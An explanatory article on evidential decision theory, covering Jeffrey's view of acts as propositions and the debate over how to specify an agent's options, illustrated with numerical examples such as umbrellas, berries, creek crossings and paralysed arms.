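# Acts as propositions and what counts as an option in evidential decision theory

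## What does it mean to treat an act as a proposition?

Decision theory studies how a rational agent chooses, given its beliefs and values. In most versions, the agent should choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of the possible results, weighted by how probable the agent thinks they are. The versions differ over what an option is and which probabilities belong in the average. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave an economical answer to both questions. He treated an act as a proposition, the same kind of thing as "it rains tomorrow", and took its value to be how good the agent expects the world to be, supposing the proposition is true. This leaves open which propositions are the agent's options, a question that has turned out to be harder than it sounds.

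### Propositions, credence and desirability

A proposition is anything to which an agent can assign a probability. Philosophers usually model it as a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the proposition that it rains at a certain time is the set of all worlds where it rains then, and it is true if the actual world is one of them. Herrmann's *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (2023) describes an agent who has beliefs only about one roll of a die, so six worlds are enough, one for each face. "The die came up even" is then the set {2, 4, 6}, "the die came up greater than 4" is {5, 6}, and their conjunction is the overlap, {6}. "Or" corresponds to combining two sets, and "not" to taking all the worlds outside a set.

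An agent's credence in a proposition, written P, is the agent's subjective probability that it is true. Credences run from 0 to 1, and the credences of two incompatible propositions add up to the credence that one or the other is true. The conditional credence P(O | A) is the agent's probability for O on the supposition that A is true, which equals P(A and O) divided by P(A). With a fair die, the probability of a six given an even number is one third. If P(A) is zero, the division is undefined, so Jeffrey's theory covers only propositions that the agent considers possible.

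Desirability, written V, is the expected value of the world on the supposition that a proposition is true. To compute it, divide the ways in which A could turn out into outcomes O, exactly one of which must happen, and take the weighted average:

V(A) = sum over outcomes O of P(O | A) × V(A and O)

V appears on both sides of the formula, which makes it look circular, but each V(A and O) is the desirability of a more specific proposition than A, and we can break that down further if there is any reason to. In practice, we stop where further detail makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. We can also start with a value u for each single world. In *Decision*, Jeffrey writes the desirability of A as E(u | A), the expectation of u given A.

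To see how the formula works, suppose a walker can take her umbrella or leave it at home. She wants to stay dry and mildly dislikes carrying things. She assigns a value of 10 to a dry walk without the umbrella, 8 to a dry walk with it, 0 to a wet walk without it, and −2 to a wet walk with it (because the wind has turned it inside out). Her credence that she will get wet is 0.4 if she leaves the umbrella and 0.05 if she takes it.

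V(take) = 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × (−2) = 7.5

V(leave) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

So she should take the umbrella. She could also have divided the outcomes by the weather. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.4 whatever she does, that without the umbrella she gets wet exactly if it rains, and that in rain the umbrella fails one time in eight. Then taking it in the rain is worth 7/8 × 8 + 1/8 × (−2) = 6.75, taking it in dry weather is worth 8, and the average is 0.4 × 6.75 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.5, as before. In general, the desirability of A is the same however one divides the outcomes.

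The weights are conditional on A, which can produce odd-looking results. Jeffrey describes someone who intends to kill himself if he is dishonoured. He assigns a desirability of −100 to being dishonoured and living on, and 0 to being dishonoured and dead. Yet the desirability of "I am dishonoured" is only about −2.9, because he is about 97% certain that he will be dead if he is dishonoured. A proposition's desirability therefore measures everything the agent expects to come with it.

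### Jeffrey's definition of an act

Jeffrey defines an act, on page 84 of the 1983 edition of his book, as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases"; both Herrmann and Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, quote the phrase. By this definition "I take the umbrella" is an act for the walker, and to choose it is to decide to make it true. To evaluate it she supposes it true and sees how good the world then looks, which is all that the formula requires. (Jeffrey also had a second account, on which an act is a shift in the probabilities of several propositions.)

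He defines acts this way because he sees human agents as part of nature, so their acts are ingredients in states of nature (*Frameworks for preference*, 1974). A complete description of a world where the walker gets soaked mentions both the rain and the fact that she left her umbrella on its hook. A set of worlds can therefore pick out an act just as well as it can pick out a spell of weather, and acts don't need a separate category.

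Skyrms points out that this has practical advantages in problems where an agent makes several choices in sequence. When the walker decides tonight whether to leave the umbrella by the door, taking it tomorrow is a possible consequence of leaving it there. Tomorrow morning, taking it is something she can do, and by the afternoon it is a settled fact. On Jeffrey's approach, taking the umbrella is the same proposition throughout, and only her credence in it and its role in her deliberation change. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the agent in this picture as assessing her own options from something like a third-person perspective, and counts this as arguably a weakness, though perhaps one without consequences.

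Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, still the core decision theory in economics, distinguishes states of nature, outcomes and acts. An act in this theory is a function from states to outcomes. Leaving your umbrella at home, for example, is the function that assigns a wet walk to rain and a comfortable walk to dry weather. The agent has credences about the states but not about the acts, and must have preferences among all such functions, however unrealistic.

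Jeffrey thought that last demand was unreasonable. One of the functions might pair a coin landing heads with a thermonuclear war next week and tails with fine weather. To take that gamble seriously, an agent would have to revise her views about what causes wars and weather, which would change the credences her preferences were supposed to reveal. Jeffrey made this complaint about Frank Ramsey's earlier theory, and Herrmann applies it to Savage. In Jeffrey's own theory, the agent ranks only propositions she considers possible and their logical combinations.

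On page 84, as Herrmann reports it, Jeffrey also considers an agent who abstains from deciding, and suggests that one might represent her act by the sure event, the proposition that is true in every world. This makes some sense, because "making true" what is true anyway changes nothing, and supposing it leaves every credence unchanged. Suppose the walker's credence that she will take the umbrella is 0.5, whatever the weather (whether she may have a credence about an act she is still choosing is disputed). The desirability of the sure event is then 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.75.

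That figure falls between the values of her two options, and it had to. If A and B are incompatible, and w is the probability of A given that one of them is true, then

V(A or B) = w × V(A) + (1 − w) × V(B)

which can never be higher than both V(A) and V(B). So abstaining, on this representation, never scores above the best definite option. It is a peculiar sort of rival to the others in any case, because it is compatible with all of them. An agent who abstains will still do something or other, and the sure event is silent about what. Staying at home would be different, a definite act with a desirability of its own. Herrmann sets the abstaining agent aside and works with the usual assumption that the options form a partition, so that exactly one of them comes true.

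### Acts and options

Jeffrey uses the word "act" both for what a person does and for what the person evaluates when deciding, and these are better kept separate. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) imagines someone who comes across a shrub on a Sunday afternoon and eats one of its berries, which is in fact a blueberry. The person has eaten a berry, eaten a blueberry, and eaten a berry on a Sunday, and Schwarz treats these as three descriptions of a single act. But the person may not know that it is Sunday. The person may also think that the berry could be a poisonous tutsan berry, and ought to take that risk into account before eating it. So what the person evaluates must leave open what sort of berry it is, even though the act itself is the eating of a blueberry.

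An act is what the agent actually does, with all its properties, known or unknown to the agent. An option represents an act in the agent's decision problem, and the agent compares its expected value with those of the alternatives. In these terms, Jeffrey proposes that options are propositions. The walker's act makes "I take the umbrella" true, but so would many other acts, such as taking it with the left hand or the right, quickly or slowly.

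The "power" in Jeffrey's definition can be quite ordinary. Schwarz compares falling out of a helicopter with reaching a junction on a hike. The person falling will reach the ground whatever she thinks or wants, but whether the hiker turns left or right depends on her beliefs and desires and on how she combines them in a decision. Schwarz thinks decision theory needs only this dependence, not a stronger kind of free will.

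Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the option with the highest desirability, computed from ordinary conditional probabilities as in Jeffrey's formula. Its rival, causal decision theory (CDT), weighs outcomes by what the option would bring about. Joyce (2022), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, describes Jeffrey's agents as choosing on the basis of evidence that good results will follow, and reports the causal theorists' complaint that this fails to separate what an act causes from what it merely indicates. The two rules differ over which probabilities to use, but both need a list of options before they can be applied.

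### What the formula leaves out

Jeffrey's formula does not supply the list, because it applies to every proposition alike. The walker can use it on the weather. If it stays dry, she is as likely as not to be carrying the umbrella, so the desirability of "it does not rain" is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. For "it rains" the same calculation gives 0.5 × 6.75 + 0.5 × 0, or about 3.4. Here are her propositions in order:

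| Proposition | Desirability |
|---|---|
| I leave the umbrella and stay dry | 10 |
| It does not rain | 9 |
| I take the umbrella | 7.5 |
| The sure event | 6.75 |
| I leave the umbrella | 6 |
| It rains | 3.4 |

This ranking is reasonable. As Jeffrey remarks, you can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that you cannot affect the weather. In *The Logic of Decision*, the section "Acts as Propositions" comes directly after one called "Preference between News Items", and desirability behaves like a measure of how welcome a piece of news would be. But "Make the most desirable proposition true" is useless advice to the walker, because two propositions rank above taking the umbrella and she has no way of ensuring either. The advice has to be to choose the best of her options, and the desirabilities do not determine which propositions are options.

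The conditions on preference that underlie the theory also give acts no special treatment. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that if an agent's preferences among propositions meet these conditions, then some credence function and desirability function fit them, with the preferred proposition always having the higher desirability. The conditions include consistency (if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C) and the averaging behaviour already described. They do not always fix the numbers uniquely, which has troubled economists more than philosophers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a proposition counts as an act only because of its content, which is something the agent has the power to make true.

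Someone therefore has to judge which propositions have that sort of content, and Skyrms points out that this requires causal judgment. This is slightly awkward for Jeffrey, who thought the principal virtue of his theory was that it makes no use of causal notions. None appear in the formula, but it is hard to see what "within the agent's power to make true" could mean if it has nothing to do with what the agent can cause.

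In a 1977 note on how preferences change, which Herrmann quotes, Jeffrey wrote that deliberation is "a matter not only of clarifying your preferences, but of identifying your options." Herrmann objects that nothing in Jeffrey's theory identifies the options. Either the theorist stipulates them from outside, or the agent is supposed to have found them by a process that the model leaves out. Savage's theory has the same gap, since a ranking of all possible acts does not show which of them are available today. But the gap is more conspicuous in Jeffrey's theory, because he had made a point of putting the agent and her acts inside the model.

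Anyone who uses decision theory to predict what people will do or to advise them needs to know what counts as an option, because an agent's credences and values do not settle what she will or should choose until we know what she is choosing between. Schwarz allows that someone who studies decision problems in the abstract can perhaps ignore the question. Such a person could treat the options as part of the statement of a problem, like the payoffs.

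EDT's answer depends on which options are on the list, though not on how the outcomes are divided. Taking the umbrella is worth 7.5 whether the walker divides the outcomes by wetness or by weather. But if she lists "I leave the umbrella and stay dry" as an option, it ranks highest, with a value of 10. She might well do what it describes, but the only way she can try is to leave the umbrella at home and hope to stay dry, which is worth 6.

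## How specific should the description of an option be?

"I leave the umbrella and stay dry" is a bad option because it describes the weather as well as what the agent does. The same mistake is harder to spot when the description is true of something the agent can do. In Schwarz's shrub example, the berries are in fact blueberries. Suppose the person looking at them has a credence of 0.3 that they are blueberries and 0.7 that they are poisonous tutsan berries, whether or not she eats one. Eating a blueberry is worth 5 to her, eating a tutsan berry −50, and leaving the shrub alone 0.

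V(eat a blueberry) = 5

V(eat a berry) = 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × (−50) = −33.5

V(leave the shrub alone) = 0

If "eat a blueberry" is on her list of options, EDT ranks it highest, so by EDT she should eat even though she thinks the berries are probably poisonous. Her expected utility for that option is calculated on the supposition that she eats a blueberry, which carries no risk of poison, so the calculation leaves out the doubt that should have stopped her. CDT has the same problem, as Schwarz notes, because she would not be poisoned if she were to eat a blueberry. Jeffrey's definition of an act doesn't help, since she can make "I eat a blueberry" true just by eating a berry.

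Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, gives an example of an agent who doubts her own abilities. Jane is hiking and comes to a fast, thigh-deep creek. She can ford it (which includes getting across), look for an easier crossing upstream, or turn back. She is strong enough to ford it, but she seriously doubts that she is. Suppose that getting across here is worth 10, going upstream 6, turning back 2, and losing her footing −40, and that she gives herself an even chance of getting across. "Ford the creek" then scores 10, the highest of the three options, but trying to ford it is worth only 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−40) = −15. Hedden explains that the probability of trying and failing to ford the creek, given that she fords it, is zero, so the formula gives no weight to how bad failure would be.

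Hedden denies that Jane ought to ford the creek. She is in no position to know that she should, nobody would call her irrational for walking upstream, and nobody who knew what she believed would predict that she'd wade in. The description of the option is faulty in both his example and Schwarz's because it includes a fact that the agent is unsure of and cannot settle by choosing.

### Descriptions that include too little

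The obvious remedy is to make the description less specific. "Eat a berry" leaves the type of berry open and gets the right score. But a less specific description can also leave open things that the agent could have settled. Jeffrey's desirabilities are averages, so the value of a broad option depends on how the agent expects to carry it out.

Suppose a traveller can take a fast train (worth 10), take a slow train (worth 2), or walk (worth 5). She knows her habits, so she expects that if she takes a train, it will be the slow one nine times in ten. She lists two options, "take a train" and "walk".

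V(take a train) = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

So she walks, although she could have boarded the fast train standing at the platform. 2.8 is a reasonable forecast, and a friend betting on her journey would be right to use it. But it is useless as a basis for her own choice, because she is treating which train she boards as something outside her control.

With a broad list of options, evidential decision theory can also recommend an act that the best choice excludes. *Options for Decision Theory* (Mullen 2018) describes a driver, Nim, who is stuck in a congested lane and will in fact change lanes illegally. If he changes lanes, he should accelerate to avoid slowing the traffic there. If he stays in his lane, accelerating will send him into a truck. His best choice is to stay in his lane and not accelerate. Suppose the values are as follows, and Nim's credence that he will change lanes is 0.98,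 whatever he does with the pedal.

| | Accelerate | Don't accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Change lanes | 6 | 3 |
| Stay put | −100 | 10 |

If his options are "accelerate" and "don't accelerate", they score about 3.9 and 3.1, so he should accelerate. If his options are the four combinations, he should stay put and not accelerate. Both lists are partitions, so the usual requirement that exactly one option comes true doesn't tell us which list to use. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, asks for a single privileged way of specifying an agent's options, so that the advice doesn't depend on how they happen to be divided.

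### Adding broad options to specific ones

The traveller's mistake was to list "take a train" instead of the two trains. Listing all three would do no harm, since the fast train scores 10 and "take a train" still scores 2.8. According to Schwarz, the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel argued in 1983 that adding "A or B" to a list that already includes A and B is always harmless in EDT, but not in CDT.

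The EDT half follows from averaging. Let A and B be incompatible options, and suppose that no option on the list has a higher value than "A or B". V(A or B) is a weighted average of V(A) and V(B), and both weights are positive because the agent considers both options possible. Since neither V(A) nor V(B) is above this average, neither can be below it, so all three values are equal. A disjunction can therefore rank top only if each of its members ties with it, and an agent who picks the disjunction will do one of the best things available however she carries it out. The same is true of longer disjunctions.

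This can fail in CDT. Suppose an agent can open the left box, open the right box, or take a prize worth 7 and leave. A predictor who is right nine times in ten has already put a prize worth 10 in the box he thought she would open if she opened either. Her credence that this prize is in the left box is 0.5. CDT treats the contents of the boxes as fixed, so opening the left box is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, and so is opening the right. According to CDT, she should therefore take the 7.

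Suppose the agent also has the option "open one of the boxes". A standard way of calculating values in CDT finds an option's value under each arrangement of the boxes, then averages those values, weighted by the agent's credences in the arrangements. If the prize is on the left and she opens a box, the probability that she opens the left one is 0.9, so opening one of the boxes is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. It is also worth 9 if the prize is on the right. The disjunction therefore scores 9 and beats the safe option's 7, although she can only carry it out by opening one box or the other, and CDT values each of those acts at 5. In EDT, opening either box is good evidence that the prize is in it, so left, right and the disjunction all score 9. Whether or not those values are right, adding the disjunction doesn't change whether EDT prefers opening a box to the safe option.

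Broad options can cause trouble in EDT even when the specific ones are also on the list, although Sobel's result might suggest otherwise. Schwarz gives an example. Suppose you receive a reward worth 10 if you close your eyes unintentionally and a punishment worth −10 if you close them intentionally, while keeping them open is worth 0. You have no way of making yourself close them unintentionally, so you sensibly plan to keep them open. Given that plan, if your eyes do close, the probability that you closed them unintentionally is high, say 0.9.

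V(close my eyes) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8

V(intentionally close my eyes) = −10

"Close my eyes" ranks highest, even when "intentionally close my eyes" is also listed as an option. But if you choose to close them, you will do so intentionally and be punished. The value of 8 still lies between 10 and −10, as averaging requires, but the proof doesn't apply here because it assumed that both members of the disjunction were options, and you can't choose to close your eyes unintentionally. So a broad option is safe in EDT when it covers only things the agent could choose, but it can mislead when it also covers things that might merely happen to her. The case raises the same problem for CDT.

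### Lewis's definition

In his 1981 article *Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher David Lewis proposed a definition that seems to deal with broad options. An agent's options form a partition of propositions that distinguish worlds by what the agent does. The agent can make any one of these propositions true at will, but cannot make anything stronger true at will. (One proposition is stronger than another if it entails the other but not the reverse, as "I take the fast train" is stronger than "I take a train".) In Lewis's words, the agent's options are "the most detailed specifications of his present action over which he has control".

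This excludes "take a train", because the traveller can make the stronger proposition about the fast train true. It excludes Nim's "accelerate" for the same reason, and it doesn't allow overlapping options. Hedden nevertheless thinks the creek case is a counterexample to it. He attributes to both Jeffrey and Lewis the view that a set of propositions can serve as the agent's options if they are mutually exclusive, the agent is able to bring about each of them, and no other such proposition could be added. Jane is able to ford the creek, so on this view fording it is one of her options.

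This criticism of Lewis is unfair, but the reason it is unfair reveals a problem with his definition. Schwarz's *What are our options? (again)* gives the argument using a man who isn't sure that a button is a light switch, and it applies equally to the berries. If "she eats a blueberry" belonged to a partition of the kind Lewis describes, the other members would have to cover all the remaining worlds. "She doesn't eat a blueberry" would cover them, but she can make something stronger true: that these are blueberries and she leaves them alone. That stronger proposition would therefore have to be an option instead. Another option would then have to cover the worlds where the shrub is a tutsan, but she can't make any such proposition true, because the shrub is not a tutsan. Hence there is no such partition, and neither eating a blueberry nor fording the creek is an option on Lewis's definition.

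The same reasoning also rules out "she eats a berry" as an option, because she can make something stronger true, that she eats a berry and it is a blueberry. As Schwarz argues in *What are our options?*, if I can raise my hand at will, I can also make it true at will that I raise my hand and Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon, since Caesar did cross it. Any fact outside my control can be added, so all my options would have to entail all such facts, and they would not cover the worlds where those facts are false. Lewis wanted the options to form a partition, and in many ordinary situations his definition yields no options at all.

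Hedden's criticism of Jeffrey is fairer, because the definition on page 84 of *The Logic of Decision* does seem to count fording the creek as an option. But Hedden also quotes a later remark in which Jeffrey describes an option, to a first approximation, as a sentence the agent can be sure is true if he wishes it to be. Jane can't be sure of getting across just by wishing it, so that description would exclude fording. Hedden misreads Lewis, but his underlying complaint is sound, and Schwarz agrees that Lewis went wrong by ignoring what the agent doesn't know. If I am certain that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, it does no harm for all my options to entail that he did. The entailment does matter if I'm unsure whether he crossed and raising my hand on a quiz show would be betting that he did.

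Schwarz's first repair was to add the condition that no option may entail a fact that is outside the agent's control and that she isn't certain of. Her options are then the strongest propositions that she can make true and that meet this condition. This is meant to exclude "eat a blueberry" and leave "eat a berry", but taken literally it excludes both. The proposition "she eats a berry or these are blueberries" is true whatever she does, because these are blueberries. She isn't certain of it, because for all she knows the shrub is a tutsan and she will leave it alone. "She eats a berry" entails this proposition, so the condition excludes it too. A similar disjunction excludes "she leaves the shrub alone". Schwarz can't just ban such contrived facts, since he needs one himself to explain why "I raise my hand and my shoelaces stay undone" is not an option for someone who could have tied them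 but doesn't know they are undone.

### Ability, Cover and Maximality

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz starts again with three separate conditions. They use the modest sense of "can" from his hiking example, in which an agent can make a proposition true if some decision available to her would make it true. A decision is available to her if she would make it given suitably different beliefs or desires.

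A proposition is an option only if the agent is able to make it true. A hiker at a junction can't lift off into the sky, so that isn't one of her options. Flying might well have the highest desirability of anything she can think of, but it would be absurd to call her irrational for staying on the ground.

**Cover** requires that, for anything the agent can make true, there is an option such that, if she chose it, that thing would be true. Suppose a traveller can take the fast train, but would end up on the slow one if she chose "take a train". A list containing only "take a train" and "walk" then fails Cover, because she wouldn't take the fast train whichever option she chose.

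Maximality requires that no option entail another. This excludes "raise a hand" when "raise my left hand" is on the list, and "close my eyes" when "intentionally close my eyes" is on it.

Cover can require very detailed options, since there are many ways to board a train. Koon limits the detail to what the agent can control. If someone can't choose to move her hand six micrometres rather than seven, the two movements aren't separate options for her. This still leaves more options than anyone could list, and Koon suspects that every account of options will have this problem once somebody fills in the details.

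Philosophers often defend conditions like Maximality by arguing that without them the theory contradicts itself. Mullen illustrates this with a shopper who wants a red jumper and no other colour. If "buy a red jumper" and "buy a jumper" are both options, the first is better, so it seems she ought to buy a red jumper and ought not to buy a jumper. But Mullen shows that we can avoid the contradiction without changing which acts count as options, by saying that the agent ought to do the best option and whatever it entails. The eye-closing case is a better argument for Maximality, because there the broad option ranks highest.

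The three conditions are much less useful against descriptions that include too much. The berries are blueberries, so the person at the shrub can make it true that she eats one, and "eat a blueberry" passes Ability. A list containing only that and "leave the shrub alone" also passes Cover and Maximality. If she adds "eat a berry", Maximality rules out that sensible description and keeps the one that includes too much, because "eat a blueberry" entails "eat a berry". The conditions also miss some descriptions that include too little. "Close my eyes" and "keep them open" pass all three when they are the only items on the list.

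Schwarz doesn't claim to have proved the conditions, and he knows they are incomplete. He pictures each available decision as fixing a tiny region in the space of possible worlds, where everything is as it would be if the agent made that decision. An option widens one of these regions to include possibilities that the agent can't rule out, and the widened regions must not overlap. For example, if the agent can't rule out that a berry is poisonous, the region for eating it must widen to include worlds where it is. The conditions don't specify how far to widen a region. One natural suggestion is to widen it until the agent could be certain of making the option true.

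### What the agent can secure

How much of the future should an option describe? Douglas Portmore, a moral philosopher, argues in *What Are Our Options?* that an agent's options at a time are the actions, or sets of actions, that are "scrupulously securable" by her at that time. A review of his 2019 book, *Opting for the Best*, describes the control he requires as something we exercise directly over those of our attitudes that respond to reasons.

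Mullen discusses a well-known case where the specificity of the options matters. Professor Procrastinate has been invited to write a chapter for a prestigious anthology. Nothing would prevent him from writing it, but he knows that if he accepts he will keep putting it off, and nothing he can do now, including promising himself, would stop the delay. Suppose accepting and writing is worth 10, declining 0, and accepting without writing −10, because it would annoy the editors. Suppose also that he gives himself a one in twenty chance of writing the chapter if he accepts.

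V(accept) = 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−10) = −9

If "accept and write" is an option, it is the best one, with a value of 10. If his only options are "accept" and "decline", he should decline. On a view like Portmore's, he should decline because he can't ensure today that he will write.

The professor's calculation has the same form as the traveller's, but the broad description is right for him and wrong for her. She can settle which train she takes by boarding it, so she shouldn't treat her choice as something to predict. Whether he writes next month depends on what he will want then, and today he has to predict that, much as he would the weather.

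Even when an agent can secure a whole course of action, it may be a mistake to consider only complete courses. Mullen reports an example of Sobel's in which an agent must pull one of two levers, a or b, and then pull one of them again. Either every pull of a pays $2 and b pays nothing, or every pull of b pays $3 and a pays nothing, and she thinks these equally likely. Pulling b first would jam a. She can commit herself now to both pulls, or pull a, see whether it pays, and then choose the better lever. Pulling a and waiting gets her $4 or $3, an average of $3.50. In CDT the complete courses are worth less: $2 for a twice, $2.50 for a and then b, and $3 for b twice. So if she considers only complete courses, she will pull b twice and lose the chance to use what she would learn by pulling a first.

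EDT goes wrong here in a different way. Suppose she expects that if she pulls a first, she will see whether it pays before choosing her second pull. Then she will pull a again only if it has just paid out, so "pull a twice" is excellent evidence that a is the lever that pays, and its desirability is close to $4. But if she therefore commits now to pulling a twice, she can expect only $2. As in the blueberry example, the description of the option includes good news about the outcome. Her list of options needs to include "pull a and leave the second pull open", which specifies less of the future than she could decide now.

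Securability therefore helps to settle how far ahead an option should reach, but does not remove the difficulty about ignorance. If the berries are blueberries, a person who decides to eat one secures that she eats a blueberry, even if she is fairly sure that the berry will poison her. Mullen notes that writers on moral options have less reason to worry about this difficulty, because they mostly rank options by the facts and not by what the agent believes.

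## Are options bodily movements or attempts?

Someone who doesn't know what kind of berry she is looking at can still be fairly sure that she can put one in her mouth. This suggests that options should describe only what an agent does with her body, and leave everything else to her credences. On this view, the hiker at the creek chooses only to move her legs in a certain way, and whether that gets her across depends on the creek.

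### Basic actions

Philosophers of action call something we do in this immediate way a basic action, meaning that we don't do it by doing something else. I turn on a light by flipping a switch, and I flip the switch by moving my finger, but normally I don't do anything else in order to move my finger. Small (2018), in *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge*, explains why it seems that there must be basic actions. Knowing that one makes a Gibson by adding a cocktail onion to a Martini is of no practical use to me unless I know how to mix a Martini. That may depend on knowing how to do something simpler, but the chain has to end in something I can just do, or I could never begin.

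Small reports that Arthur Danto and Donald Davidson restricted basic actions to bodily movements, such as raising an arm or clenching a fist, while others include practised skills like tying a shoelace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes Davidson's example of someone who flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a burglar. Davidson thinks this is one action, a bodily movement, which we can describe by its various effects. In his view, all we ever do is move our bodies, and what happens after that is "up to nature". This seems to be the division decision theory needs between what the agent chooses and what she can only assign probabilities to.

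Some philosophers doubt that there are basic actions. Michael Thompson argues that anyone who pushes a stone along a path does so partly by pushing it along the first stretch, and that every intentional action similarly begins with a smaller one. But an option can have parts, as long as the agent can choose it without further planning, and Small concludes that basic actions can have stages related as means to ends. A more serious problem for the view that options are bodily movements is that whether our bodies move also depends partly on nature.

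### Raising an arm as good news

Schwarz is fairly sure that he could raise his arms if he wanted to, but there is a small chance that his muscles have just stopped working. He argues that raising his arms should therefore not count as one of his options.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.01 that her arm is paralysed. Paralysis has a utility of −1000 for her. Being healthy with her arm down has a utility of 0, and being healthy and raising it has a utility of −1, because raising it takes effort and gains her nothing. If she is able to raise it, the probability that she will is 0.5. She can't raise a paralysed arm, so given that she raises it, she is healthy and her utility is −1.

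V(raise) = −1

There are two ways she might not raise her arm. She might be paralysed, which has a probability of 0.01, or she might be able to raise it but leave it down, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. So the probability that she is paralysed, given that she doesn't raise it, is 0.01/0.505, or about 0.0198.

V(do not raise) = 0.0198 × (−1000) = about −19.8

According to EDT, she should therefore raise her arm, because raising it would be good news. This result doesn't depend on the even split. If she were almost certain to leave her arm down, leaving it down would still score about −10, and if she were 90% likely to raise it, leaving it down would score about −92.

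This is a bad recommendation even if, as defenders of EDT think, an agent should care about what her choices indicate. She can't choose to learn that her arm isn't paralysed. If it is paralysed and she decides to raise it, she will find out that it is. Schwarz thinks CDT makes the same mistake if we calculate the value of raising the arm by supposing that she raises it, since this supposition also rules out paralysis.

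The obvious solution is to treat the attempt, rather than the movement, as the option. To attempt something is to set oneself to do it, whether or not one succeeds. If a paralysed person is as likely to attempt the movement as a healthy one, the agent's credence that she is paralysed stays at 0.01 whether or not she makes the attempt.

V(try to raise) = 0.01 × (−1000) + 0.99 × (−1) = about −11

V(do not try) = 0.01 × (−1000) = −10

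Under EDT, she should now leave her arm alone. The possibility of paralysis lowers the value of both options by 10, and they differ only in the effort.

### How sure must the agent be?

"Raise my arm" and "eat a blueberry" both seem to be bad options because the agent isn't sure of them. Schwarz considers two ways of making this precise. Under Modal Certainty, a proposition is an option only if the agent has credence 1 that she can make it true. Under Deliberational Certainty, a proposition is an option only if she could rationally come to have credence 1 in it merely by making a decision.

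Both conditions exclude raising the arm. The agent is only 99% sure that she can raise it, and if she decided to, she would still be only 99% sure that it was about to go up. Now suppose she has two berries in front of her and knows that one is a blueberry and the other a poisonous tutsan berry, but not which is which. She can be certain that she is able to eat the blueberry, because she could pick up either berry and one of them is the blueberry. So "eat the blueberry" satisfies Modal Certainty, but it fails Deliberational Certainty because she still wouldn't know which berry to pick up if she decided to eat the blueberry.

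Deliberational Certainty gives the right answer here. If a blueberry is worth 5 and a tutsan berry −50, "eat the blueberry" has a value of 5, which is higher than the value of leaving both berries alone. But she can only pick one without knowing which it is, and the expected value of that is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−50) = −22.5.

The general case for Deliberational Certainty is also stronger than the case for Modal Certainty. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe observed that someone who decides to raise her arm normally knows that it will go up without having to watch it. Skyrms's models of deliberation also imply that an agent who chooses an option becomes certain of it. People usually defend Modal Certainty by arguing that decision theory advises an agent from her own point of view. Schwarz finds this unconvincing because a rational agent can be unsure of her own beliefs and desires, which are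 part of her point of view.

Neither condition fixes the arm example by itself. Both exclude "raise my arm" but not "do not raise my arm", since a paralysed arm will stay down anyway and she can keep a healthy one down. If we delete the options that fail, she is left with one option, although she can almost certainly do either thing. We need to replace raising the arm with something she can be certain of, and an attempt to raise it looks like a good candidate.

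### Action omnipotence

Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, argues that attempts are unsuitable as options too. Standard decision theory compares the expected values of actions on the supposition that the agent performs them. Pollock thinks this comparison makes sense only if the agent can't fail to perform them, an assumption he calls action omnipotence.

In his example, he is deciding whether to go to a movie or stay at home with a book. To get to the movie he would have to take a bus, and there is a 50% chance that the drivers are on strike. Suppose the movie is worth 10, the book 6, and waiting for a bus that never comes 0. Going to the movie scores 10, because if he goes, there is no strike. But setting out for the movie is worth only 5, so he should stay at home. Nothing in the classic texts suggests that the actions they discuss are a special kind that can't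 fail. Jeffrey discusses taking a bottle of red wine to a dinner party, and Savage discusses breaking an egg into a bowl.

Pollock argues that restricting the theory to basic actions won't help. We want advice about making coffee or going to the movies, not just about moving our fingers. Also, the same kind of movement can be basic on one occasion and not on another, since someone with a paralysed finger can move it with her other hand. Even simple movements can fail. Suppose somebody offers you $10 to wiggle your left index finger in ten minutes, or $100 to wiggle your right one, which is paralysed now and may not have recovered by then. The theory scores wiggling the right finger at 100, however unlikely you are to recover.

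Treating options as attempts handles this case well. Trying to move the right finger is worth 100p dollars, where p is the probability that you will be able to move it if you try, so you should try if p is more than 0.1. Pollock once thought that treating options as attempts solved the whole problem. He finds a hint of the same idea in a passing remark by Jeffrey, who also had his own analysis of trying.

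But Pollock came to think that we can't always try. Suppose I show you a wooden block, burn it in an incinerator, and then ask you to paint it red. According to Pollock, nothing you could do would count as trying. Your belief that the block is gone stops you, so you couldn't try even if I had tricked you and the block was safe. If I had burned it but you thought it was sitting in front of some paint sprayers, you could try to paint it by switching them on.

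Pollock thinks that trying to do something usually means trying to carry out a plan for doing it. You may be unable even to try to paint a block if you have no plan, have no paint, or don't know which block to paint. You also decide before you act, even if only by seconds, so when you decide, you can't be certain that you will still be able to try. The standard theory could safely be applied to an action only if P(A | try A) and P(can try A) were both 1, and Pollock doubts that any action meets both conditions.

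### Pollock's replacement rule

Pollock's solution is to let agents keep choosing between ordinary actions but to score each action A by V(try A), the value of trying to do it. This value allows for the chance of failure and counts the bad effects of trying in full. Multiplying the value of doing A by the probability of succeeding if one tries would scale down those effects, even though they occur when the attempt fails too. Someone who tries to move a boulder with a pry bar will get tired, and may pull a muscle, whether or not the boulder moves.

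V(try A) doesn't allow for the chance that the agent won't be able to try. If you are planning an air attack in a war game, your opponent may destroy the plane before you can use it. But multiplying V(try A) by the probability of being able to try doesn't work either. Suppose you will get $10 whatever happens. Doing A would get you another $10, but you have only a 50% chance of being able to try it. Doing B would get you another $1, and you will certainly be able to try it. Either action will succeed if you try it.

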